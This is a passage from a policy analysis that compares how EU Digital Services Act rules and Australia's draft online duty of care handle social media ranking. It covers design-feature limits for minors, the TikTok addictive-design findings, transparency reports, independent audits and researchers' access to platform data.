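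The facts remain disputed. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced payments for one TikTok campaign that benefited Georgescu to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival. TikTok told the Commission that it had found no evidence of a network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign, according to a US House Judiciary Committee staff report published in February 2026. Before the repeat election in May 2025, the campaign group Global Witness tested the feed with a few new accounts and found that TikTok showed them nearly three times as much far-right content as all other political content. That result is troubling, but a test with a few accounts cannot show whether the cause was manipulation, a large number of enthusiastic supporters or TikTok's ranking weights.

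A breach of Articles 34 and 35 depends on whether TikTok diligently assessed a foreseeable risk and took reasonable measures against it. The Commission therefore does not need to settle who paid for the videos or whether they changed the election result. A failure to do so is easier to prove than an effect on votes, which the experiments on feeds and political attitudes suggest would be very hard to detect. By February 2026, 14 months after opening the case, the Commission had published no findings on it, although it had issued preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design.

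In Australia, a campaign like Georgescu's would mostly fall outside the safe-environment duty. Videos praising a candidate are lawful, and coordinated liking is not on the draft's list of serious harms. The eSafety Commissioner could act if the videos incited violence, or perhaps ask whether a platform had identified the risk. Australia's next federal election is due by 2028, so it could be held within months of the duty taking effect.

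## Limiting ranking and feed design for children

A company can often keep a risky feature if it has assessed the risk and can justify keeping the feature. Both laws are stricter for children. Australia's law requires social media platforms to switch off a list of features for under-16s, while the EU asks platforms to give minors safer settings and less intrusive ranking. In February 2026, the European Commission told TikTok that it would probably have to change its app's basic design.

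### The features Australia switches off

The Australian Government's September exposure draft requires social media services to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that five design features do not operate for anyone in Australia under 16. Most of these features encourage people to stay on a service or return to it. Recommender features select more posts to suit the user, and endless feeds remove points where the user might have stopped. Feedback features, such as like counts, bring people back to see how a post is doing. Time-limited posts disappear, so people who stay away miss them.

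The fifth, the logged-in feature, is odder because having to log in does not in itself keep anyone scrolling. The drafters apparently thought the pressure to create an account draws users in in its own right.

The feedback feature covers only reactions to the user's own posts and the number of people who follow them for notifications. A 14-year-old could still see that a stranger's video had two million likes. The list omits streaks (counts of how many days in a row two people have messaged each other), autoplay and push notifications, though the draft would let the minister add them. According to The Point, the power that the minister later gave up concerned the lists of harmful content, so the separate power over design features may have survived.

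The Senate returned to the subject in November, and its committee's report discusses expanding the protections against harmful design, treating certain features as harmful by law, and holding services to different standards for children and adults. The Greens' deal with Labor may have widened the protection beyond children. The draft protected only children from design features, but The Queenslander reports that the deal's fines over addictive algorithms concern harm to "users". Braue also reports that users will be able to opt out of addictive features.

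The draft's list already included infinite scroll. It is less clear whether the new protection covers autoplay and game-like rewards, because a video that starts by itself is not an algorithm in the ordinary sense. The answer depends on how the Act defines its terms.

### How the feature rule fits with the account ban

Since 10 December 2025, certain social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. The penalties apply to companies, not to children or parents. The eSafety Commissioner initially treated ten platforms as covered, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and X.

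According to Mallesons, the draft feature rule applies to social media "whether through an account or otherwise". A child who obeys the ban has no account, so is little affected by recommender features, which under the draft's wording depend on account information, or by feedback on posts the child cannot make. The main feature left is the endless feed, which many sites show to logged-out visitors.

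A company cannot tell whether a logged-out visitor to its site is a child or an adult. It could check everyone's age, or it could give all logged-out visitors a feed that ends. The second option needs no extra personal data, though the company would lose some viewing by adults who never log in.

The rule could do more for children who hold accounts despite the ban. A 14-year-old who claims to be 18 gets the full adult app. Under the draft, a platform that could reasonably have detected the child would breach the duty of care by running these features, as well as breaching the account ban.

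The ban now depends partly on the same features. Public Spectrum's *Updated regulations target dopamine-driven social media features used by young Australians* reports that revised rules define the covered platforms by their use of recommender systems, endless feeds and feedback features. A service without any of these features might escape the ban and admit younger users. The largest companies are unlikely to drop features that do so much to keep people on their apps, but a smaller one might.

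Services outside the ban would have a looser duty: they could keep their design features running but would have to protect everyone under 18 from harm associated with them. These services include messaging apps, interactive games and dating services, according to Mallesons, and AI chatbots, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's September media release. Unlike a social network, a game could show a 12-year-old an endless feed if it controlled the harm.

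Children who get round the ban by lying about their age also lose some protections. Several platforms offer teenagers accounts with stricter settings, but Australians under 16 can no longer open one using their real age.

### What the EU asks for

Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms that minors can access to take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure a "high level of privacy, safety, and security" for them. It covers every platform too large for the small-firm exemption, not just the very large ones. A platform cannot avoid this duty by stating in its terms that it is for adults if it does nothing effective to keep children out.

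Article 28 also prohibits advertisements based on profiling when the platform is aware with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. There is no equivalent prohibition for ordinary posts, so a platform may still use a 15-year-old's profile to choose the next video.

The Commission published guidelines on Article 28 in July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies. On ranking, they recommend prioritising explicit signals that a child gives deliberately, such as choosing a topic or pressing "not interested", over implicit signals that the platform has to interpret, such as how long the child watched. They also recommend letting minors reset their recommendations completely, and discourage platforms from using data about what children do on other sites.

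This would change the invented example of the 17-year-old whose feed ranks a friend's band rehearsal against a stranger's crash-diet video. Raising the weight on watch time, an implicit signal, put the diet video first. A like is closer to an explicit signal, and if the platform ranked on likes alone, the rehearsal would rank first, with 0.20 against 0.05. But the guidelines do not set a number for the weight, so a platform could lower it from 0.3 to 0.2, report that it had followed the advice, and still show the diet video first.

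The EU guidelines recommend that, by default, minors' accounts be private and have autoplay, push notifications, streaks and disappearing posts turned off. They also advise against exposing minors to features aimed mainly at engagement, such as infinite scroll. Minors can usually change these defaults, which makes the guidelines weaker than the Australian rule, but the guidelines cover more features and protect people until they turn 18.

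Some European politicians want stricter rules. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and restrictions on addictive design. The Irish Times' *Addictive online features should be disabled by default* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee wants such features off by default and doubts that a blanket ban for under-16s would be a comprehensive solution. The committee's chairwoman, Kiera Keogh, blamed infinite scroll for keeping children online "far beyond what they would want".

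### The TikTok case

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and issued preliminary findings on addictive design on 6 February 2026. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. In its view, constantly rewarding people with new videos feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts them on "autopilot".

The Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how the features could harm the physical and mental wellbeing of its users, including minors and vulnerable adults. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. Its evidence included TikTok's own risk assessments, internal data and documents, scientific research, and interviews with experts on subjects including behavioural addiction.

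TikTok already had safeguards, including a daily limit of 60 minutes for under-18s, which teenagers could extend by entering a passcode. The Commission considered the time-management tools too easy to dismiss and noted that parental controls take time and skill to use. Documents from a Kentucky lawsuit, reported by American public radio in October 2024, support its view of the time limit. In TikTok's own test, the limit cut teenagers' average daily use from 108.5 minutes to 107.

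The Commission said TikTok should change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them. The findings are preliminary and not legally binding. The Commission can close such a case by accepting binding commitments, as it did over TikTok Lite's rewards, or find a breach and impose a fine.

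The three sets of demands overlap less than the shared talk of addictive design suggests:

| Feature | Australian draft, under-16s on social media | EU guidelines, all minors | Commission's preliminary view of TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendations | Must not operate | Allowed, with priority for explicit signals | TikTok should adapt them |
| Endless scroll | Must not operate | Platforms should not expose minors to it | TikTok should disable it over time |
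| Autoplay | Not listed | Off by default | Contributes to addictive design |
| Push notifications | Not listed | Off by default | Contribute to addictive design |
| Vanishing posts | Must not operate | Off by default | Not at issue |
| Streaks | Not listed | Off by default | Not at issue |

The Commission based its TikTok demands on the duty to deal with systemic risks, which covers adults as well as children, so a redesign could change the app for everyone.

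In May 2024 the Commission opened a case against Meta that covers possible behavioural addiction and "rabbit-hole" effects on Facebook and Instagram, as well as age checks. Its preliminary findings of April 2026 concerned a different part of that case, Meta's failure to keep children under 13 off both services. Mondaq's *UK government commits to introducing social media restrictions for children* summarises the complaint as a failure to identify, assess and mitigate the risk of under-13s gaining access. The age limit at issue comes from Meta's own terms.

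### Who has to prove what

To prove a breach of the draft Australian under-16 rule, the eSafety Commissioner would have to show that a social media service ran a listed feature for a child and could reasonably have prevented it. The Commissioner would not have to show that the feature affected the child, because the draft provides that the listed features "are taken to have negative behavioural impacts". An investigator could quickly establish that a feed has no end, whereas the European Commission took two years to reach preliminary findings on TikTok under the Digital Services Act.

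Companies can still dispute harm under the "reasonably practicable" test, which considers its likelihood and degree. A company could accept that the law treats like counts as having negative impacts, then argue that those impacts are too small to justify an expensive change. This argument would be weak for like counts, which cost little to hide, but stronger for a video app whose whole interface is an endless feed.

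The presumption does not apply to 16- and 17-year-olds. The draft requires services to protect them from "harms associated with the operation of design features", so the regulator would have to establish harm. The Commission has a similar burden in an EU case. It has to show that TikTok assessed a foreseeable risk badly or did too little about it, but it doesn't have to prove that TikTok made a particular teenager ill.

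Australia's list of features saves time but is less accurate. Few studies isolate the effect of a single feature on children, and the evidence on vanishing posts is particularly thin. This lends some support to Johnson and Ambrose's call for rules aimed at demonstrable harms. A school's photo-sharing network with a "load more" button would legally have an endless feed, even if the photographs gave children little reason to keep scrolling. The minister could exempt the whole service, but the draft contains no procedure for removing a feature from the list if good research later showed it to be harmless.

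Iyer, quoted by Computer Weekly, makes the best case for putting the burden on companies. Iyer would have designers show that their products lack features known to harm children, just as food manufacturers have to show that theirs are free of ingredients known to cause cancer. This works for food because toxicologists can test an ingredient, but the effect of a design feature is harder to isolate. In internal Meta research that the article cites, more than a third of teenage girls often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users. The figure is disturbing, but it does not separate the effect of ranking from the effects of the posts themselves or of the users' age and sex.

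Companies could run the missing experiments. A fairer version of the Australian rule might presume that listed features are harmful unless a company shows otherwise in a randomised trial whose data the regulator can inspect. Companies would then have a reason to publish what they know.

### Age checks for everyone

To treat children differently, a platform must know which users are children, so it may have to check adults' ages too. This is the main civil-liberties objection to both approaches. An age check may require a face scan or an identity document, and it can shut out adults who have no documents or need to stay anonymous.

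Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety* records the Australian Human Rights Commission's evidence on the account ban. The Commission's view was that safety by design, including a digital duty of care, could be a more proportionate way to protect children than relying on age. But the duty of care that Parliament later passed still depends on knowing who is under 16, and the bill that reached the Senate included provisions on age assurance (any method of checking or estimating age). The Senate committee considered whether these provisions were proportionate, how they would affect privacy and whether they could restrict access to lawful services.

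Suppose a platform has 10 million users aged 16 or over and 500,000 younger users. Its face-scanning software wrongly places 3% of the older users under 16 and misses 10% of the younger ones. If the platform scans everyone, 300,000 older users must prove their age in some other way, and 50,000 children get through. If it scans only accounts that look young from its records, and these include 5% of the older users, it scans 500,000 older users and wrongly flags 15,000 of them, assuming the error rate stays the same. But it then never checks children whose accounts look like adults' accounts.

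Governments answer the objection partly by pointing to this kind of screening. Platforms already hold evidence of age, such as how long an account has existed, so most adults may never have to do anything. Australian law also bars platforms from making government identity documents the only way to prove age. In the EU, Article 28 does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. This is in some tension with the guidelines, which describe a self-declared date of birth as unreliable and recommend stronger checks for riskier services. The Commission has responded with an app that lets people prove they are old enough without giving the platform their name. The app protects privacy well if people trust the issuer, but it does not help someone who has no accepted document.

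Platforms would not need to check ages if they changed the design for everyone, for example if TikTok removed endless scrolling. But adults who like the endless feed would object, and a legislature that wants to leave them the choice would have to require age checks again. Turning a feature off by default reduces this conflict only slightly, because a child can turn it back on as easily as an adult can.

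### Early evidence from Australia and the UK

In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts under the ban, more than two for each of the country's roughly two million people aged between 10 and 15. But the total is of accounts, not children, and includes dormant ones. It does not show how many children kept their accounts or opened new ones.

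A survey of parents that the eSafety Commissioner published in March is more informative. The share who said their child had a social media account fell from about half before the ban to just under a third afterwards. On those figures, the ban plainly had an effect, but roughly three in five of the children with accounts still had one. Parents may also be unaware of some accounts, which would make the true figure higher.

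Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws* says platforms did a "shoddy job" of carrying out the rules and that the prospect of fines has done little to deter them. Facebook and TikTok are facing investigation, according to the headline of The Nightly's *Australia social media ban*. A bill to strengthen enforcement passed the House of Representatives on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*, and a Senate committee backed it in August. The bill would double the maximum penalties and let the Commissioner compel documents from platforms and third parties. MLex's *Australian Senate inquiry backs stronger enforcement powers for social-media ban* (2026) notes concerns that those powers are broad enough to reach children and parents.

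These results matter for the feature rule because a platform that cannot identify a 14-year-old's account to close it also cannot switch off the endless feed for that child. The Australian Government has confirmed that the formal review of the ban must begin before December 2027. If the duty of care starts no earlier than 25 November 2027, the review will begin with almost no evidence about the feature rule.

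The UK directly regulates what recommender systems show children. Since 25 July 2025, Ofcom, the communications regulator, has expected platforms with risky recommender systems to filter pornography and material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. Shortly before the duties began, the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, tested accounts posing as a 15-year-old girl who had sought out and engaged with such material. It judged that 97% of the videos recommended to them on Instagram Reels and 96% of those on TikTok's For You feed were harmful. These figures describe a vulnerable child's feed rather than an average one.

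Global Witness tested TikTok before and after the duties took effect, using seven accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in the UK. It found that in both periods the app's search suggestions led to pornography within a few taps, even with restricted mode on. TikTok said it had removed the videos and improved its suggestions. Seven accounts are too few to show how many children see such material, but the tests show that the filter let some of it through. The UK has since moved closer to the Australian approach. According to Mondaq, Parliament has given ministers a power to restrict children's use of social media, and they must have due regard to addictive design when using that power.

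## Publishing information and commissioning independent audits

People outside a company can see whether a teenager's feed has an end, but not how much weight the software gives to watch time or whether a bedtime reminder reduced late-night use. The EU requires platforms to publish some of this information on a fixed timetable, and the largest must pay an independent auditor every year to check that they are following the law. Under the September draft in Australia, the eSafety Commissioner would decide which platforms must publish information and what they must include.

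### What platforms publish in the EU

The most basic disclosure is the description of ranking that Article 27(1) of the DSA requires in a platform's terms and conditions. Platforms must tell users about significant changes to these terms, and very large platforms must publish the terms in the official languages of all member states where they operate.

An accurate description of a ranking system can still give users little information. Of the two invented posts at the start of this comparison, post A was more likely to get a like and post B a reply. The sentence "replies count for more than likes" is true whether a reply is worth 10 likes or 1.5. At 10, B ranks first, with a score of 0.45 against 0.20. At 1.5, A ranks first, with 0.115 against 0.11. The company could therefore reverse the order without changing its terms.

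Twitter disclosed much more in 2023, when it published a large part of its ranking code and a set of weights. A reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes. The DSA doesn't require companies to publish figures like these. Companies argue that spammers would exploit them, which is a reasonable concern, since someone running a network of fake accounts would know to reply instead of liking. But determined spammers can learn roughly the same thing by experiment, which ordinary users can't do.

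Platforms must also publish transparency reports, which are mostly about moderation. Firms above the small-firm exemption report once a year, and very large platforms report twice. They count the posts they acted against, the complaints they received and the errors their automated systems made. Very large platforms also report how many moderators they have for each EU language. The Commission set a common template in November 2024, and companies began collecting data for it in July 2025. Before that, each company chose its own categories, which made figures hard to compare across platforms.

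These reports include some ranking decisions because the DSA counts demotion as a form of moderation. A platform that demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the rules must give the author its reasons, and online platforms send copies of these statements to a public database. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court found that Twitter had not properly explained to a user, Danny Mekić, why it had restricted the visibility of his account. But a company can say that halving the score of a "borderline" post, one that comes close to breaking the rules, is ordinary ranking. The author then gets no explanation, and the demotion does not appear in the figures.

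Article 42 also requires platforms to publish the documents that bear most directly on recommender systems. Within three months after the audit, a platform must publish its risk assessment, the audit report, the measures it took and its reply to the auditor. Platforms may remove some material from the public versions, but the Commission and the national coordinator receive the full documents.

### Australia's notices and publication orders

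The Australian Government's draft gives the Commissioner two ways to make information public. One is a notice requiring a single provider to write a "transparency report" on how safe its service is for Australians. The Commissioner can ask how well the provider's measures work, which features increase the risk of harm, and how the service performs against benchmarks the Commissioner names. The notice can require one report or a regular series, with each report covering between six months and two years. The provider gets at least 28 days to write a report.

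To issue a notice, the Commissioner must be satisfied that it would improve transparency, accountability or industry practice, and must consider the burden on the company. The notice must give reasons and explain how the company can seek a review. Afterwards the Commissioner may publish the report or a summary, without personal or confidential information. At present eSafety can publish only summaries or aggregated results, according to Mallesons, so a company's actual answers could become public for the first time.

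The other tool is a legislative instrument requiring every provider in a class of services to publish specified information on its own website. The class can be based on the services' risk or their number of Australian users. The information can include moderation figures, complaints and the median time to resolve them, suspended accounts, average numbers of active users, and risk assessments. Such an instrument could come close to the EU's system, at least for the biggest platforms. The Commissioner can also list kinds of information that providers may withhold.

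| | EU | Australian draft |
|---|---|---|
| How the ranking works | Always, in the terms of every platform above the small-firm exemption | Only if the Commissioner asks |
| Moderation figures | Yearly, or twice a year for very large platforms | Only if the Commissioner orders it |
| User numbers | Every six months | Only if the Commissioner orders it |
| Risk assessments | Yearly, for very large platforms | Only if the Commissioner orders it |
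| Independent audit reports | Yearly, for very large platforms | No duty to commission an audit |

A standing duty to report applies without anyone having to invoke it. Researchers can compare one year's report with the next, and platforms must publish even if the regulator is short of staff or a minister would prefer less friction with American companies. But companies that have to report on everything every year tend to reuse the same text, and the fixed questions may miss important issues.

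The Commissioner can use a notice to request exactly the information needed. Suppose a platform tripled the weight on watch time for 17-year-olds in October and the Commissioner heard about it in November. A notice covering the previous six months could produce an answer before Christmas, if the final law does not bar notices from covering past periods. In the EU, the public might wait more than a year for the next published assessment. The Commission can demand documents sooner but does not have to publish them. The Australian advantage depends on the Commissioner hearing about the change, and a standing duty on platforms to describe their ranking is one way a regulator might hear of it.

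The Commissioner has used similar powers before. In March 2024 eSafety sent notices to Google, Meta, X, WhatsApp, Telegram and Reddit, asking what they were doing about terrorist and violent extremist material. It also asked Telegram and Reddit about child sexual abuse material. X was fined A$610,500 in 2023 for failing to properly answer a notice about child sexual abuse material, and a court challenge to that notice failed in 2024.

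Under the draft, a company that ignored a notice or a publication order could be fined up to 6,000 penalty units, or about A$10.9 million. That is a tenth of the maximum for breaching the duty of care itself, which Mallesons puts at about A$109 million. A company whose honest report would reveal a serious breach might therefore pay less by staying silent. It could not refuse on the ground that the report would incriminate it, and the draft protects only individuals from having their reports used against them. The Commissioner could still demand the same facts through an investigation, so silence would probably do little more than delay disclosure. Parliament raised the maximum fines before passing the bill, and these amounts may have changed too.

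### How an EU audit works

Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform to have an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The audit covers all the platform's due diligence duties, from handling complaints to offering a feed without profiling, and any promises it has made under the EU's voluntary codes of conduct. A delegated regulation, a detailed set of rules the Commission makes under powers in the DSA, has set out the audit method since early 2024.

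The platform must first choose an auditing firm with expertise in risk management and the technical skill to examine algorithms. The firm cannot have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. Several firms can share the work, which is useful because few people can both run an audit and read ranking code.

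The platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an account of its algorithmic systems. It must also let the auditor access its data and premises, and must answer the auditor's questions. The auditor decides which duties carry the highest risk of a mistake and concentrates on those.

The auditor has to reach its conclusions with "reasonable" assurance, a term from financial auditing that means a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor needs enough evidence to say that the company complied, whereas the weaker "limited" assurance that companies often buy for their environmental reports lets an auditor say only that it noticed nothing wrong.

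That evidence can come from interviews, documents, samples and tests. The delegated regulation's definition of a test includes measurements and experiments on algorithmic systems. For example, an auditor checking an Article 27 description could take a copy of the ranking software, remove one prediction at a time and count how many of the top ten posts change. Suppose removing the predicted reply changes four posts in ten, and removing the predicted like changes fewer than one. If the platform's terms list likes but not replies, they omit one of the most significant criteria, which breaches Article 27.

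The option without profiling is also fairly easy to test. The auditor can rank posts for two accounts that follow the same people, swap their viewing histories and see whether the order changes. If it does, the feed is still using behaviour. If the auditor runs 300 such tests and finds no change, it can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce 300 clean results only about one time in 20. On a platform where 2.25 million people use the option, up to 22,500 of them could still be getting a profiled feed. Whether that counts as compliance is a judgement, and the auditor has to decide in advance how large an error would matter.

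Risk duties need a different audit approach. For Article 34, the auditor examines how the company identified its risks, what data it used and whether it tested its assumptions with the people affected. For Article 35, the auditor considers whether the measures fit the risks and compares the risks before and after each measure. In the earlier example, where an evening rule cut late-night use among 16- and 17-year-olds from 13% to 10.5%, an auditor would want to see the trial's raw data and know who chose the outcome to measure.

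The auditor rates compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative. "Positive with comments" means that the platform complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the platform supplied. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the overall opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

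The platform has one month from receiving the recommendations to adopt an "audit implementation report" describing what it has done about each one. It can decline a recommendation, but it must justify the refusal and say what it will do instead to deal with any breach. If an audit report were delivered on 28 August, the implementation report would be due by 28 September, and both documents would be public by 28 November. The audit opinion does not bind the Commission, which can investigate a platform with a positive opinion or take no action over a negative one.

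### The published rounds

The first 19 platforms and search engines published their first audits in late November 2024 and a second round a year later. The third round was due at the end of November 2026. Most companies chose large accounting firms. In the first round, EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Google's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, which specialises in testing algorithms.

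Several large platforms received a negative overall opinion in 2024, which sounds more dramatic than it is. Imagine a platform with 60 audited duties that fails 15 of them one year and one the next. Its overall opinion is negative both times. Another platform might go from one failure to none, and its opinion would improve by one or two grades after a much smaller change. The conclusions on particular duties are the ones worth comparing, and for ranking there are four:

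| Duty | What the auditor can check | How clear the pass mark is |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27: explain the ranking | Whether the terms match the software | Fairly clear, except for how much detail is enough |
| Article 38: option without profiling | Whether the option exists in each recommender system and ignores behaviour | Clear |
| Article 34: assess the risks | Whether the company looked in the right places with good data | Unclear |
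| Article 35: reduce the risks | Whether the measures worked and were proportionate | Very unclear |

A positive conclusion on Article 38 is therefore more informative than one on Article 35. A change between audit rounds is also easier to interpret for Article 38, because a platform that moves from negative to positive has probably fixed a control. For the risk duties, the same change might result from a new auditor, a new benchmark or a better-written assessment.

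In the first round of audits, some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This is understandable, since an accounting firm does not want to contradict the regulator a few months later. But the Commission tends to investigate the duties people worry about most, so these audits lack conclusions where they would be most useful.

### Can a platform's own auditor be trusted?

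The most common objection is that platforms choose and pay their own auditors. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argued in *Taming the Few* (2021), before the DSA passed, that auditors could be captured because they would depend on a few very powerful clients. An auditor that loses one of Google's contracts has few other platforms to work for. The ten-year limit is also generous, and the ban on other services covers only those related to the audited matters, so a firm can still earn large fees for tax advice to a platform it audits.

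Defenders of this arrangement reply that companies have long paid for their own financial audits, which investors still find useful. An auditor that approves a platform the Commission later fines will also lose credibility with its other clients. The negative opinions in the first round are only limited evidence that auditors are willing to disappoint the companies that pay them, because a breach such as a missing button is hard to overlook and easy to fix. An auditor that wanted to please its client would be more likely to go easy on the duties to assess and reduce risks, where hardly anyone outside could tell.

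The EU could reduce auditors' conflict of interest without paying for the audits itself. The Commission could assign the auditors and add the cost of each audit to the annual supervisory fee that very large platforms already pay. Companies would probably object to opening their ranking code to a firm they had not chosen, and the Commission would have to run a tender for every platform.

The lack of agreed benchmarks seems the more serious problem. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) warned that audits without clear standards can give false assurance that a company is following the law. Suppose a platform's benchmark for eating-disorder content is to review 90% of reported videos within 24 hours. The auditor finds that it reviewed 93% in that time and reaches a positive conclusion. The share of teenagers' views going to crash-diet videos could have doubled over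 the same year without changing that result, because hardly anybody reports a video that the recommender system picked for them.

One defence of the audit rules is that nobody could have written good benchmarks in 2023, because nobody outside the companies had the data. On this view, early audits partly help find out what can be measured, and the rules at least make the auditor examine the company's benchmarks openly. That was a fair defence of the first round of audits, but it gets weaker with each round in which the Commission does not choose even a few common measures, such as the share of minors' viewing that takes place between midnight and 5 am.

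### What Australia has instead of an audit

The Australian draft did not include a duty to commission an independent audit. In its report five days before the vote, the Senate committee listed transparency measures and investigative powers among the bill's key provisions, but not audits, although it did consider how to make risk assessments more effective. The reported terms of the deal between Labor and the Greens do not mention audits either. The law as passed therefore very probably has no such duty.

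Earlier in the year, a government paper on the duty of care listed "audit powers" among the formal powers eSafety would have, according to Biometric Update. That phrase could mean that eSafety would do the auditing itself or that it would order a company to hire an auditor. The draft has no power of that name.

The draft relies on the company's written risk assessment, which the regulator can request, rather than on an auditor. If the Commissioner prescribes benchmarks for those assessments, a transparency notice can require a company to report its results against them. This deals with the weakest part of the EU system, because the company would not set the standard it is measured against. But no independent body checks the figures unless eSafety does, and eSafety has to supervise far more services than the European Commission does under the DSA's top tier.

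The Commissioner might be able to get an audit indirectly. If a company seems to be in breach, the draft allows a remedial direction requiring it to take "specified action" to avoid future breaches, which could include hiring an outside expert to test a recommender system. A company might also offer an audit as part of a settlement. The UK has a clearer power, under which Ofcom can require a "skilled person", paid by the company, to report on a particular problem. This costs much less than auditing every company annually and lets the regulator choose the question, but it begins only after the regulator suspects a problem.

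### A notice rule that nobody has had to follow

Australia's news media bargaining code has included a rule on disclosing algorithm changes since 2021. The code's main purpose is to make large platforms negotiate payments to news publishers, but it also requires a platform to give registered news businesses at least 14 days' notice of a planned algorithm change that is likely to significantly affect the traffic it sends them. Publishers had complained for years that a change at Facebook or Google could suddenly remove a large part of their audience.

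The duty to give 14 days' notice applies only to platforms that the treasurer designates. No treasurer has designated one, so no platform has ever had to give the notice. Google and Meta signed deals with publishers, which removed the immediate reason for designation. Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals, and the government responded by working on a separate charge, the News Bargaining Incentive, which it has since revised.

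The code's supporters can argue that the threat of designation worked, because publishers got paid. But the threat did nothing for the notice rule, since the private deals did not depend on platforms disclosing ranking changes to anyone else. The duty of care is less exposed to this problem because the Commissioner can act without the treasurer and has a record of sending notices. An order covering a whole class of services is more vulnerable, because it is a legislative instrument that either house of Parliament can veto.

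The rule would have required notice before an algorithm change, which neither the DSA's annual documents nor the Australian draft's transparency reports provide. Its threshold was the change's effect on traffic, so a platform could not have avoided it by calling a large change routine tuning. But platforms would have had to notify only publishers, not users, and Google objected that this would give news businesses an advantage over every other website. A public notice would answer that objection, but it would also inform spammers.

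## Giving researchers access to platform data

Risk assessments, transparency reports and audits mostly contain what a platform or its auditor chose to measure. Independent researchers can ask different questions, but for years they relied on companies to provide data voluntarily. In February 2023 X ended free access to its API (application programming interface), which lets outside software request data directly. It later charged about US$42,000 a month or more for its larger packages. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services*, by the UK regulator Ofcom, describes the same trend, with fewer such tools and more legal risk for researchers.

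Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal right to data from very large platforms. Australia's law provides for a similar right, but the details depend on rules the government has yet to write.

### Public data in the EU

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see in a platform's interface, such as public posts and their view counts. Very large platforms must give eligible researchers access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that researchers apply directly to the company, which might provide an API or a searchable library of posts.

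Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data, according to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025). They may collect only what they need to study systemic risks in the EU. They do not have to work at a university. *Researchers' access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, by the Romanian regulator ANCOM, confirms that people at non-profit organisations qualify.

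The main weakness is that the company handles researchers' applications, although it may have reasons not to want the research done. Public data also reveals little about ranking. A view count of two million does not show whether the views came from the recommender system or the author's followers, or how many viewers were 16.

### Non-public data for vetted researchers

Article 40(4) covers data that only the company holds. A delegated regulation that took effect on 29 October 2025 sets the procedure, and requests can concern recommender systems and algorithms, as Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025) notes. The regulation's preamble gives examples, including data used to personalise recommendations, individual users' viewing histories and the results of tests a company ran before launching a feature.

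In the invented example of the platform that tripled the weight it gave watch time for 16- and 17-year-olds, a vetted researcher could ask what share of views went to dieting videos in each group of the company's trial. Nobody could work that out from public data.

An application goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies through the DSA Data Access Portal, a central website that HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access* describes. Each platform publishes a catalogue of its data, but the European Commission did not require catalogues to be exhaustive, and researchers can request data that a catalogue omits.
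2. A Digital Services Coordinator checks the application. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country, but the one in the platform's home country decides. It has 80 working days, or about four months.
3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request specifying the data and how the researcher will access it, for example on a secure remote system.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously weaken security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative, and the coordinator has 15 days to rule.

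Applicants must be affiliated with a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge. As *Regulating pressing systemic risks* describes, the coordinator reviews the request before the platform receives it. This improves on the public-data route because a regulator, rather than the company, decides who qualifies. But it concentrates the work in Ireland, where Meta, Google, TikTok and X all have their EU headquarters.

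Researchers using the vetted route had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026, but none had obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the Commission and several coordinators met the platforms on 19 May to help launch the first requests.

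Even under the legal timetable, an application filed on the first day might not have led to access until the end of March. The May figure is therefore stronger evidence of a slow start than of a failed system. Still, nearly seven months after the procedure opened, and more than three years after the DSA became law, no outside researcher had used the procedure to examine a ranking system.

The legal test may cause further delay. According to the policy paper *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, every request must be based on systemic risk. Researchers often want the data to find out whether a risk exists, but they have to explain in advance how the data will help them study one. Coordinators who read the test strictly could favour questions about known harms.

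### Enforcing access to public data

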